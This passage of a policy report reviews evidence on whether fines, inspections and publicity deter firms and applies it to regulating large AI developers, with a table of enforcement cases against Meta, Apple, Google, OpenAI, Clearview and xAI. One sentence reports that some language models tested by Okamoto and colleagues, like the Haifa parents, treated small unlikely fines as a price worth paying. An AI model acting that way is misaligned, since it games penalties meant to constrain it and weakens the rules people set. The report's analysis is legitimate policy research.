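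The same three researchers then studied a larger federal program. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, describes a lottery that OSHA used to choose among 13,251 especially dangerous sites between 2001 and 2010. This time the researchers knew exactly which sites had been in the draw. The sites OSHA chose had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over the year of inspection and the next three years. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100, slightly above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100. Arnold Ventures called the finding highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

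The 3 percent figure probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never visited about a fifth of the chosen sites and did visit 24 percent of the unchosen ones within three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that an actual inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. The advantage of the 3 percent figure is that the researchers committed to that analysis in advance. Together, the two studies make a modest benefit likely.

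Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the sites where a visit was likely to help most. Choosing the sites with the highest expected number of injuries would have worked nearly as well.

### Effects on firms that nobody inspected

OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of American workplaces each year, so they have to rely on general deterrence. Two studies have measured this effect, and both found it was large.

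American pulp and paper mills must report their water pollution every month. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large mills in 23 jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. The mills committed 423 violations, and the authorities imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000. Spread over all the violations, that is about $2,700 each, a tiny sum for a business of this kind. Yet roughly 98 percent of mills complied in an average month, which is another example of Harrington's puzzle.

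In the year after an authority fined one mill, the rate of violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Mills don't know how tough their regulator is, and they learn from seeing it fine another mill. In the second year the reduction was only about 27 percent, perhaps because mills gradually stopped believing that the regulator was still tough.

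Whether there was a fine mattered much more than its size. A 1 percent larger fine reduced violations by 0.11 percent, so doubling a fine would cut them by about 7 percent. Formal warnings and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection had a small effect that disappeared within about a year. Most of these mills already received about one inspection a year, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen if inspections stopped.

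The main reason for caution is that the fines were not assigned at random. A state that fined a mill may have become stricter in other ways at the same time, for example by telephoning managers, and the data would not show it. All 24 fines also came from only eight authorities. Still, the effect appears even in a simple comparison, with a 62 percent difference between years that followed a fine and other years.

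Mills reported their own violations, so to avoid fines, some might have hidden their pollution instead of reducing it. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, including in the year after a fine, and found no sign that they did. Employees can also go to prison for deliberate misreporting, which makes it a risky way to avoid a $48,000 fine.

The other study, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020), concerns publicity. In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It did not tell the public about the cutoff. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a plant with a $41,000 penalty was much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA was more likely to publicize it. The study compares what happened afterwards at other workplaces near plants just above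 the cutoff and near plants just below it.

Regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Johnson looked at almost 10,000 later inspections of workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometers of a penalized plant. Inspectors found 0.4 fewer violations per visit when that plant's penalty was just above the cutoff than when it was just below. If press releases caused the whole difference, one release prevented 0.4 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7, violations per visit, a fall of 73 percent from the average of 2.3. But the margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 violations, and the effect shrank to 0.7 when Johnson included workplaces up to 50 kilometers away.

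Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. A 2017 draft of his paper gave this often-quoted number as "at least 40", even though its estimate of the effect on nearby workplaces was almost the same, so the number depends heavily on how one counts the benefits of an inspection. The finding that publicity changed behavior at nearby workplaces is much firmer.

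A press release led to 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometers where unions were strong, but had no effect where unions were weak. Managers who feared only OSHA should have reacted in both kinds of area. Johnson concluded that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. In terms of the compliance condition, employers were deterred mainly by the other losses, L, rather than by the fine, F.

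Violations of the rules named in the original case fell by the same number as violations of other rules, so employers were not just learning which rules OSHA cared about. At the publicized plants themselves, inspectors later found fewer violations overall, but there was no clear change when Johnson left out visits prompted by complaints, referrals or accidents.

General deterrence requires managers to hear about penalties against other firms. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) reports a survey of 233 American firms in several industries. Only 42 percent of respondents could identify a severe penalty that the researchers had chosen as a prominent case in their industry, though 89 percent could recall some enforcement action against another firm. About 63 percent said they had taken some step in response to such a case.

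The 63 percent figure is self-reported, and managers may want to appear responsive. Firms that could recall more cases were more likely to report taking action, but as Johnson notes, the causality could run the other way, because managers who already work hard on compliance probably follow enforcement news more closely. Thornton and colleagues think that most of the firms already complied for other reasons, and that news of a penalty mainly reassured them that they weren't foolish to comply and reminded them to check their routines.

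The paper mills Shimshack and Ward studied seem to calculate the odds of a fine and adjust, while the managers in the survey seem to treat compliance as normal and penalties as a reason to keep it up. Both accounts could be right, because if most firms comply by habit, a fine mainly affects the few that would otherwise break the rules, and those few account for nearly all the violations.

### Inspections and auditors in Gujarat

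For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. Those plants complied only slightly more than the others.

The researchers suspected that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The extra inspections were assigned at random and mostly reached plants that weren't extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from an economic model fitted to the data, not from the experiment itself, but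 it is consistent with the finding that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with better targeting.

The regulator targeted its visits well although it knew little about how much each plant polluted. Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. They had already tested one way to get better information, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

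Gujarat required many plants to hire private auditors, who measured pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer. When researchers had other people repeat the measurements, they found that auditors had routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit at plants that were well above it.

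The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other teams to check some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate work. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most if the regulator learned how much they polluted.

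Those plants faced the same pollution limits and penalties as the others, but false audits no longer protected them. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the checks had the largest effect. It does show that an audit requirement can exist for years and produce mostly false reports. Illinois will also let each large AI developer hire its own auditor, but will prohibit financial ties beyond payment for the audit.

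Random inspections had a larger effect in California than in Gujarat. One possible reason is that California sampled only dangerous industries, so a random visit was likely to find something worth fixing. Another is that many workplace hazards are cheap to remove once noticed, whereas a plant usually knows that it is polluting and has to pay to stop. If the second reason is right, the advice that comes with an inspection matters more for injuries than for pollution.

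### Fines that backfire and reviews that disagree

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini found that a fine made a breach more common, contrary to Becker's model. They studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Six of them introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for parents who came more than ten minutes late to collect their children. The number of late parents rose and settled at about twice its earlier level. When the centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents kept coming late.

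One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about making a teacher wait, and the fine turned waiting into a service they could buy. Another is that parents learned from the fine the worst that could happen, whereas before they might have feared that the center would refuse to keep their child. The small size of the fine matters in both explanations, and a fine of 500 shekels would presumably have brought parents in on time. Some of the language models that Okamoto and colleagues tested reacted similarly to small, unlikely fines.

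The day-care result comes from parents, not companies, and is more relevant to small, automatic penalties than to a lawsuit by an attorney general, which is clearly a public accusation rather than a bill. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for failures in registration filings is fixed, predictable and trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. A developer could reasonably treat it as a fee for filing late, though this matters less if the missed filing also leads to an investigation.

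Reviews of the wider literature disagree about how well sanctions work. In a 2014 systematic review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson and colleagues pooled studies of many kinds of corporate offense and found no consistent deterrent effect from punitive sanctions alone. Combinations of measures, such as inspections with education and penalties, had better results. In a 2011 review of environmental enforcement, quoted by Johnson, Gray and Shimshack called rigorous monitoring and enforcement the "number one motivator" for many facilities.

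The difference in scope may explain part of the disagreement. Large paper mills report their discharges every month, so researchers can see a change in behavior soon after a fine. Price-fixing and accounting fraud stay hidden for years, and a rise in known cases may only mean that investigators have improved. The average effect across all corporate crime could therefore be weak even if the effect is strong where authorities can see what firms do. Both reviews predate Johnson's press-release study, the federal inspection lottery and the Gujarat inspection results. These later findings add support for publicity and targeting but not for inspections in general.

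### Which results carry over to large AI developers

All of these studies measured the effect of additional enforcement in places that already had some. Cal/OSHA could have visited any firm in the control group, and the law required authorities to inspect every paper mill in the sample once a year. The studies therefore support only the weak version of the claim, because they can't show how many mills would have complied without a regulator.

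#### Many small sites and a few giant firms

The typical firm in the California study had 34 employees and perhaps no safety specialist, so an inspector could teach it something. A large AI developer employs more people who understand its models than any of the state authorities does, so an inspector would have little advice to offer. If advice produced much of the 9.4 percent drop in injury rates in California, a similar visit to an AI developer would achieve less.

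Direct evidence on firm size points in the same direction, suggesting that the effects of formal sanctions carry over to large firms better than those of routine inspections. *When and Why Do Plants Comply* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that in the 1980s, paper mills owned by larger firms responded less than other mills to inspections but more to other enforcement actions. Levine's example of the record-keeping fines also involved very large plants, and a few multimillion-dollar penalties seem to have changed what a whole class of firms reported. That example is only a before-and-after comparison, but it is the closest of these cases to an authority that sanctions a few very large firms and monitors the rest.

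Targeting would also differ for AI developers. OSHA has to choose among millions of workplaces, and Gujarat's regulator among many hundreds of plants. An authority with five large developers can visit them all, so it has to choose what to inspect inside each one. A random visit to a developer's headquarters would probably reveal as little as a random visit to a clean factory, but an investigator who knew which safety test the company had cut short before a release could find a great deal.

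News of a sanction would reach every large developer at once, unlike the cases in Thornton's survey, which 58 percent of respondents could not identify. If Shimshack and Ward are right that firms learn how tough a regulator is from its fines, other large developers should learn a lot from the first sanction against one of them, because the new authorities have almost no enforcement record. By the same logic, they would also learn from a serious breach that went unpunished.

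The mill study is harder to apply to AI developers for two reasons. First, Shimshack and Ward assumed that mills learn only from their own regulator, but four separate authorities enforce the AI laws described earlier. A lawsuit in California might reveal little about how the AI Office in Brussels will behave. Second, the effect of a fine fell by more than half in the second year. An authority would need a new case every year or two to maintain its reputation, and it might not find one among the five companies it watches.

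The deterrent effect of publicity probably carries over only partly to AI developers. OSHA's press releases gave bad news about plants that the local newspaper otherwise ignored. Journalists already write about the largest AI developers every day, so an official statement adds less unless it reveals something only an investigator could know. Workers may matter more. The unions that made publicity effective in Johnson's study are rare in AI companies, but skilled researchers who can easily find another job have a different kind of bargaining power. Johnson suggested to the American Economic Association that social media might partly replace local news, and mentioned Google employees who use it to publicize bad practices. Much of this mechanism depends on whether staff at AI developers would leave or protest over a safety violation, as opposed to a pay dispute, and that is still an open question.

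#### Frequent harms and rare ones

Researchers could detect a 9 percent fall in injuries because injuries are common, but serious AI incidents are rare. Suppose all the large developers together have ten reportable incidents a year and enforcement reduces the true rate by 9.4 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical confidence, an evaluator would need about 170 years of data from before enforcement began and another 170 from after. A fall of two-thirds, as at the paper mills, would be detectable with two or three years of data on each side, though the evaluator still couldn't be sure that enforcement had caused it. There may never be enough catastrophes of the kind the state laws define to make such a comparison.

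An authority would have the same difficulty as an evaluator. When a mill exceeds its limit, the violation shows up in a report that an official can act on the next month. When a developer skips a test, usually nothing bad happens, and neither the authority nor the developer learns how dangerous the decision was. Authorities that enforce rules against rare disasters therefore have to check precautions, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised, rather than wait for harm. Workplace inspectors also do this when they cite a missing guardrail before anybody falls, so it could work in principle.

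However, the precautions must predict the harm. Decades of accidents show that guardrails do, but nobody has comparable evidence that a particular test of a model's dangerous capabilities prevents catastrophes. Enforcement could achieve full compliance with a testing rule without much changing the risk, and there would be no injury statistics to reveal the mistake.

As the record-keeping fines illustrate, effective enforcement may at first lead developers to report more incidents, because they stop hiding or overlooking them. When California publishes its first anonymized totals in 2027, a high number could mean that the models are dangerous or that the reporting duty is working. If an authority judged developers by the number of incidents they reported, they would also have a reason to report fewer.

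#### Settled standards and unsettled ones

A paper mill's permit limits how much it may discharge, and both the mill and the regulator can measure the discharge. When a neighboring mill is fined, managers at other mills know what to do to avoid a fine. AI safety laws are much less definite. They require developers to assess catastrophic risk and describe their methods, but there is no agreement on how much help with a biological weapon is too much or how many tests are enough.

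A developer that is unsure of the standard may be cautious and do more testing than a court would ever require. It may also decide that it could be sued whatever it does, in which case additional testing gives it little protection. Noisy test results weaken deterrence in the same way. The field studies involved little of this uncertainty, so they can't show which reaction is more likely. Their results should apply best to duties with a clear yes-or-no answer, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours of learning about it, because these most closely resemble the mills' permits.

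Developers also write part of the standard themselves, whereas a mill that saw its neighbor fined couldn't raise its own discharge limit. A developer that sees a rival sued for breaking its safety framework can start keeping its own promises, or replace them with vaguer ones that still cover the subjects the law lists. If it did the latter, a count of violations would show perfect compliance. To find out whether a sanction had deterred other developers, an authority would have to check whether they kept their promises and compare what their frameworks promised before and after the sanction.

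## The enforcement record against large technology companies

Authorities have enforced privacy and competition rules against large technology companies such as Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok for more than a decade. Google and Meta train large AI models themselves, and all four companies have as much money, legal help and political influence as any large AI developer. Their enforcement record is therefore more relevant to AI developers than that of paper mills or small factories, though researchers have far fewer cases to study.

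The table lists the main cases, with three AI firms at the end. The time to decision runs from the start of the investigation.

| Company and alleged breach | Time to decision | Sanction | Payment and appeal | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: deceiving users about privacy, contrary to a 2012 order | 16 months | $5 billion; new privacy controls | Paid under a settlement | New board committee and internal checks |
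| Meta: sending European users' data to the US | About 3 years | €1.2 billion; order to stop | Unpaid in April 2026; appeal pending | None required after a new EU–US agreement |
| TikTok: giving staff in China access to European data | About 3½ years | €530 million; order to stop | Unpaid in April 2026; court upheld the breach but not the order | Named China in its privacy policy before the decision |
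| Google: unclear use of location data | Over 6 years | €403 million; order to comply | Not payable until a court confirms it | Google says it changed its practices from 2019 |
| Apple: stopping apps from promoting cheaper offers | 13 months | €500 million; order to stop | Under appeal | New EU terms in June 2025 |
| Meta: no option that uses less personal data | 13 months | €200 million; order to comply | Meta said it would appeal | New advertising options in 2024 and 2026 |
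| Google: favoring its own services and restricting app developers | 28 months | €890 million; order to stop | Decision dates from July 2026 | Began testing changes before the decision |
| OpenAI: several privacy breaches by ChatGPT | Days for the block, 19 months for the fine | Temporary block; €15 million | Court annulled the fine | Privacy changes within about a month |
| Clearview AI: building a face database from online photos | Varied | About €95 million from four EU authorities | Unpaid | None visible in Europe |
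| xAI: sexualized images of real people | Investigations were still open when xAI acted | None before the changes | Not applicable | Restrictions in January 2026 |

### Facebook's two orders

In 2012 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about their privacy. It paid no fine, but it accepted a 20-year order that banned further deception and required outside assessments of its privacy program every two years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order.

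Seven years later the FTC (2019) charged Facebook with violating the order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. The investigation followed news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million users from an outside app. The FTC also alleged that Facebook had targeted advertisements using phone numbers that people had supplied for security. After a 16-month investigation (Tom's Guide, *Facebook Slammed with $5 Billion Fine for Privacy Fails*), Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue.

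If the allegations were right, the 2012 order failed to make Facebook comply even though it included monitoring. PwC, the accounting firm Facebook hired as its assessor, had concluded that the company's privacy controls worked adequately in the two years to February 2017. Like the auditors in Gujarat, PwC depended on the company it assessed, but that may not explain its conclusion, because it may have answered a narrower question than the one that later mattered.

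The FTC's 2019 order required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and made executives accountable for privacy decisions (FTC, 2019). But the settlement resolved any claims that Facebook's officers had broken the 2012 order (Linebaugh, 2019), so no executive paid a personal penalty.

Rohit Chopra, one of the FTC's commissioners, dissented because he thought the settlement did little about Facebook's unjust gains. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2019) noted that Facebook reported strong earnings on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that the penalty did Facebook little harm, because the company had told investors months earlier to expect a fine of up to $5 billion. Chopra's objection is more serious because the FTC never published an estimate of what Facebook had gained.

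In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had violated the newer order too. Meta rejected the charge. Some of the alleged conduct dated from before the new order took effect in 2020, so the accusation doesn't prove that the $5 billion penalty failed to deter the company. But the FTC based its accusation partly on gaps that the independent assessor had reported, which suggests that the second round of monitoring gave the agency more useful information than the first.

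### European privacy fines that companies haven't paid

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has allowed fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover since 2018. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its European headquarters takes the lead. For most large American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. European authorities had issued €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and the Irish commission issued €4.04 billion of that.

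Ireland's Data Protection Commission has collected about half a percent of the fines it has imposed. Its *Fines* lists every fine and its status as of April 2026. Adding up the entries shows that large technology companies owed €4.03 billion and had paid €17.45 million, or 0.4 percent, with €17 million coming from Meta and €450,000 from Twitter. Everybody else, mainly Irish public bodies, banks and small firms, owed €3.3 million and had paid almost 80 percent of it. In September the commission fined Google another €403 million. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put the total paid in fines to date at barely €20 million.

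Irish law produces most of this gap. The commission can't collect a fine until a court confirms it, or while an appeal is pending. A school or a credit union would spend more on an appeal than it could save, but a company with a nine-figure fine benefits from appealing even if it loses, because it keeps the money in the meantime. The commission fined WhatsApp €225 million in August 2021, and the appeal was still pending in April 2026. If the company discounts future costs at 15 percent a year and no interest accrues, the delay alone has cut the cost of the fine by almost half.

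The Irish figures are better evidence of delay than of impunity, because companies may still have to pay the outstanding fines. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion for restrictions on makers of Android phones, in a competition case outside the GDPR. The courts reduced the fine slightly, and the EU's highest court upheld the rest in July 2026, as Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports.

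Companies also gain time before a decision. A Facebook user complained in July 2018 that Meta hadn't given him all his data, but the Irish commission did not issue a draft decision until October 2025. The draft proposed a fine of €360 million to €430 million. Meta challenged it in court and lost, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026).

It's hard to find a case in which a large GDPR fine clearly changed a company's conduct. The €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023, the largest so far, came with an order to stop sending European users' data to the United States. The EU and the US reached a new data-transfer agreement before the deadline, and Meta continued the transfers. Google's €403 million fine concerned its use of location data between 2018 and 2020. Journal du Net's *La Commission irlandaise pour la protection des données inflige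 à Google* reports that Google told journalists it had substantially changed its practices from 2019 onwards. If so, the changes began before the Irish inquiry opened in February 2020 and more than six years before the fine.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) bans a list of practices by "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. Its duties took effect in March 2024. The European Commission enforces them directly, as it does the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so companies can't move a case to a slower national authority.

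The Commission opened investigations into Apple and Meta that same month, according to European Interest's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act*, and decided both in April 2025. It found that Apple had prevented app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and that Meta hadn't given users the choice of a service that used less of their personal data (European Commission, *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025).

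The Paypers reported that both companies had 60 days to comply or risk periodic penalties. Apple published new EU terms in June 2025, just before the deadline. The terms allowed developers to promote outside offers but introduced a complicated set of fees for doing so. Apple also challenged the fine in court, and in July 2026 Reporter.gr's *Ήττα της Apple στο Ευρωπαϊκό Δικαστήριο για App Store και iOS* described that case as still separate from Apple's other DMA challenges.

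Apple owed the €500 million fine whatever it did next, so the fine alone probably doesn't explain its timing. The periodic penalties were a larger threat, because the Commission can charge up to 5 percent of a company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance. On Apple's 2024 turnover of $391 billion, that is up to about $54 million a day, which would exceed the fine in 11 days.

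Meta made small concessions in stages and kept an advertising business that depends on personal data. Since November 2023 it had asked European users of Facebook and Instagram to pay a subscription or accept personalized advertising. In November 2024, after the Commission's preliminary finding but before the fine, it added a free version with less personalized ads. The Commission continued to press for changes, and in December 2025 it announced that Meta would offer users a further choice from January 2026.

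Google also began to change its conduct before its DMA fine. The Commission sent it preliminary findings in March 2025 and rejected its first concessions. By the time of the decision in July 2026, Google was testing new ways of displaying hotel, flight and shopping results, which the Commission called "substantial progress" (IO+, *Google ordered to pay €890M in EU antitrust ruling*, 2026). The Commission still fined it €890 million, despite President Trump's threat of "substantial additional tariffs" on European goods (Ziady, *Europe fines Google $1 billion for 'harming' rivals*, 2026). Google complained that it was having to remove useful features from search. The complaint may be self-serving, but it implies that compliance was a burden to Google.

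The DMA produced decisions faster than the GDPR, and the changes that followed are easier to trace. This is fairly good evidence that an authority can change how very large firms behave, at least when it orders them to change a specific practice and fines non-compliance daily. The record also suggests that such firms offer the smallest change that might satisfy the authority and then wait for its reaction, so a regulator needs enough staff to keep rejecting inadequate offers.

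### ChatGPT, Clearview and Grok

On 20 March 2023 a bug allowed some ChatGPT users to see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It also questioned the legal basis for training on personal data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI suspended access to ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. By the end of the month OpenAI had published more information about its use of data, given Europeans a way to object to training on their data, and added an age check for Italian users. It then restored access to ChatGPT in Italy.

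The Garante set a deadline of 15 May for one of its demands, an information campaign in the Italian media. It later accused OpenAI of failing to carry out the campaign, according to PPC Land (2026). If the accusation was correct, OpenAI met the demands it had to meet to return to the Italian market but not one that fell due after its return. No court has ruled on whether the accusation was correct.

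Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. A court in Rome suspended the fine during the appeal, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the full amount. In March 2026 the court annulled the fine because the Garante had lost jurisdiction. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become its lead authority in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

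OpenAI probably reacted so quickly to the Italian ban because it feared that other countries would copy it, since several European authorities had begun to look into ChatGPT. Its Italian sales were too small to explain the speed. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. A small authority can therefore have more influence than the size of its market suggests if others seem ready to follow it.

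Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces, using billions of photos collected from the internet. Between 2022 and 2024 the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities imposed about €95 million in fines and penalties and ordered it to stop processing their residents' data. Clearview has no office in the EU and argues that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria and said that the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

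Of all the cases here, Clearview's is the closest to a legal duty without a working enforcer, and the company appears to have ignored the duty, which fits the strong claim. But Clearview is much smaller than a large AI developer, and obeying would have meant deleting much of its product. It did accept restrictions at home in 2022, when it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union under an Illinois privacy law and agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States. Large AI developers have offices, staff and paying customers in Europe, so they couldn't copy Clearview's approach without abandoning the European market.

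xAI's chatbot Grok produced the fastest sequence of events. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used it on the social network X, which xAI owns, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by the 9th. On the 9th, X restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the weekend. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on the 14th. Later that day X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

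The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Ireland's commission followed in February, bringing its active large-scale inquiries into X to five, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). Both investigations began after xAI had made its main changes, so they could have caused those changes only if xAI anticipated them. The British, Indonesian, Malaysian and Californian actions could have caused the changes, but so could the newspapers, advertisers and politicians who were condemning X at the same time.

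### Fines compared with orders that restrict a service

TikTok's Irish case suggests that an order restricting the use of data can, like a ban on sales, threaten a company more than a fine. The Irish commission fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 because staff in China could access European users' data, and gave it six months to stop the transfers or bring them into line with EU law. TikTok told a court that cutting off this access would cost it billions, according to PPC Land. TikTok had reason to exaggerate the cost, but it fought hardest to have the order suspended.

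In November 2025 the Irish High Court put the transfer ban on hold because the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok would be almost impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court kept the ban on hold in April 2026, RTÉ reported. In June, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox (2026), the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law but sent the corrective orders back to the commission, because it had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions and hadn't properly explained why TikTok's new privacy measures were insufficient.

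Judges are thus most likely to suspend an order when it would cost the company a great deal and the danger to the public seems small. An authority trying to halt an AI model over a catastrophic risk could argue that waiting was dangerous, an argument the Irish commission struggled to make about data access. But the authority would need evidence of the danger, and the developer could reply that the model had not yet caused any harm. An authority that skips steps to act quickly may also lose on procedural grounds. The Irish commission lost on such grounds even after an inquiry of more than three years.

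The Italian block avoided this problem because it took effect immediately and OpenAI chose to negotiate. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia also came within days of the scandal. Such temporary measures seem to work best when a company can fix the problem in weeks and wants its users back. They would work less well against a developer that had to retrain a model, because each week of delay would raise the cost of complying and make a lawsuit more attractive.

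Orders are easier to check when they require changes that outsiders can see. Anyone could see whether ChatGPT had an age check or whether an app developer could link to its own website, but people outside Meta needed an assessor's report to know whether its privacy program had improved after 2019. Many safety obligations for AI developers concern internal testing, so an order to "improve testing" would resemble the FTC's orders more than the Commission's order to Apple.

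### Separating enforcement from publicity

In most of these cases, the company changed something after an authority began scrutinizing it, but that doesn't prove the authority caused the change. Investigations and public anger usually follow from the same event, such as a scandal, so they occur together. Critics and regulators of Grok acted in the same two weeks, and pressure from either could explain xAI's restrictions. Scandals also tend to fade on their own, as spikes in injury rates do.

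Comparing countries helps somewhat to separate the effect of enforcement from that of publicity. Journalists covered Apple's dispute with the Commission worldwide, but Apple introduced its new terms only in the EU. Bad publicity alone would have given Apple as much reason to change its terms in Japan or Brazil. The legal duty had also been in force for over a year before the Commission's order, and in the Commission's view Apple hadn't complied. This is the best evidence in the table that enforcement, rather than publicity or the statute alone, changed a large company's conduct. The comparison is imperfect because European app developers had complained more loudly than most, and Apple may have expected its European terms to attract the most scrutiny from other governments.

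Authorities also choose their cases, so the table isn't a random sample of breaches or of companies. Only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to European Data Protection Board figures cited by PPC Land. An authority with few investigators will prefer breaches it can prove and that the public cares about. Large technology companies may behave differently where breaches are hidden or of little public interest.

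This selection could bias the record in either direction. A company that fixes a problem after one phone call from a regulator never appears on a list of fines, so the list is left with the most stubborn companies and makes enforcement look weaker than it is. But regulators announce the changes they win and rarely publicize the investigations they abandon, which makes enforcement look stronger. Researchers would need the files on closed and informal cases to learn which bias is larger, and authorities usually keep those files confidential.

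## How far AI developers complied before enforcement began

Nearly all the cases against technology companies began with a complaint or a scandal, so they can't show what companies do when no authority is pursuing them. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models allow a more direct test, because the duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. If a large developer began complying with a costly duty early in that year, that would be evidence against the strong claim. If it waited to comply until the penalties were close, that would support the version about credible enforcement.

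### The EU's year of duties without penalties

During that year the AI Office relied on talks with developers, who sent it information and discussed with officials how to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office still prefers these "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, called the office's approach in the first year very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the office, so he saw the talks from the companies' side.

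Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary of the training data for any model they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Even then, they may leave out details they can't recover despite their best efforts, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. A missing summary for a model from July 2025 is therefore not yet a breach. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and had no such extension. Anyone counting breaches has to check each model separately, because a company can be overdue on one while it still has time on another.

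Developers also decided for themselves whether to let officials examine their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, which only selected partners could use, but Anthropic had not made a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, after the EU had asked for months, The Next Web reported. The Commission would not be able to demand access for about another two months.

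### Who signed the code of practice

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, drafted by independent experts, on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. It gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets its legal duties, which companies that don't sign have to show by other means.

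Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

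Most large developers made a public commitment a year before anyone could punish them. But signing was easy, and it was a poor predictor of whether a company would meet even its most visible duties.

### The missing training-data summaries

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, based on a template from the AI Office. This duty mainly helps copyright holders and has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it is useful for testing the strong claim because outsiders can see whether a developer has complied. Several of them tracked compliance.

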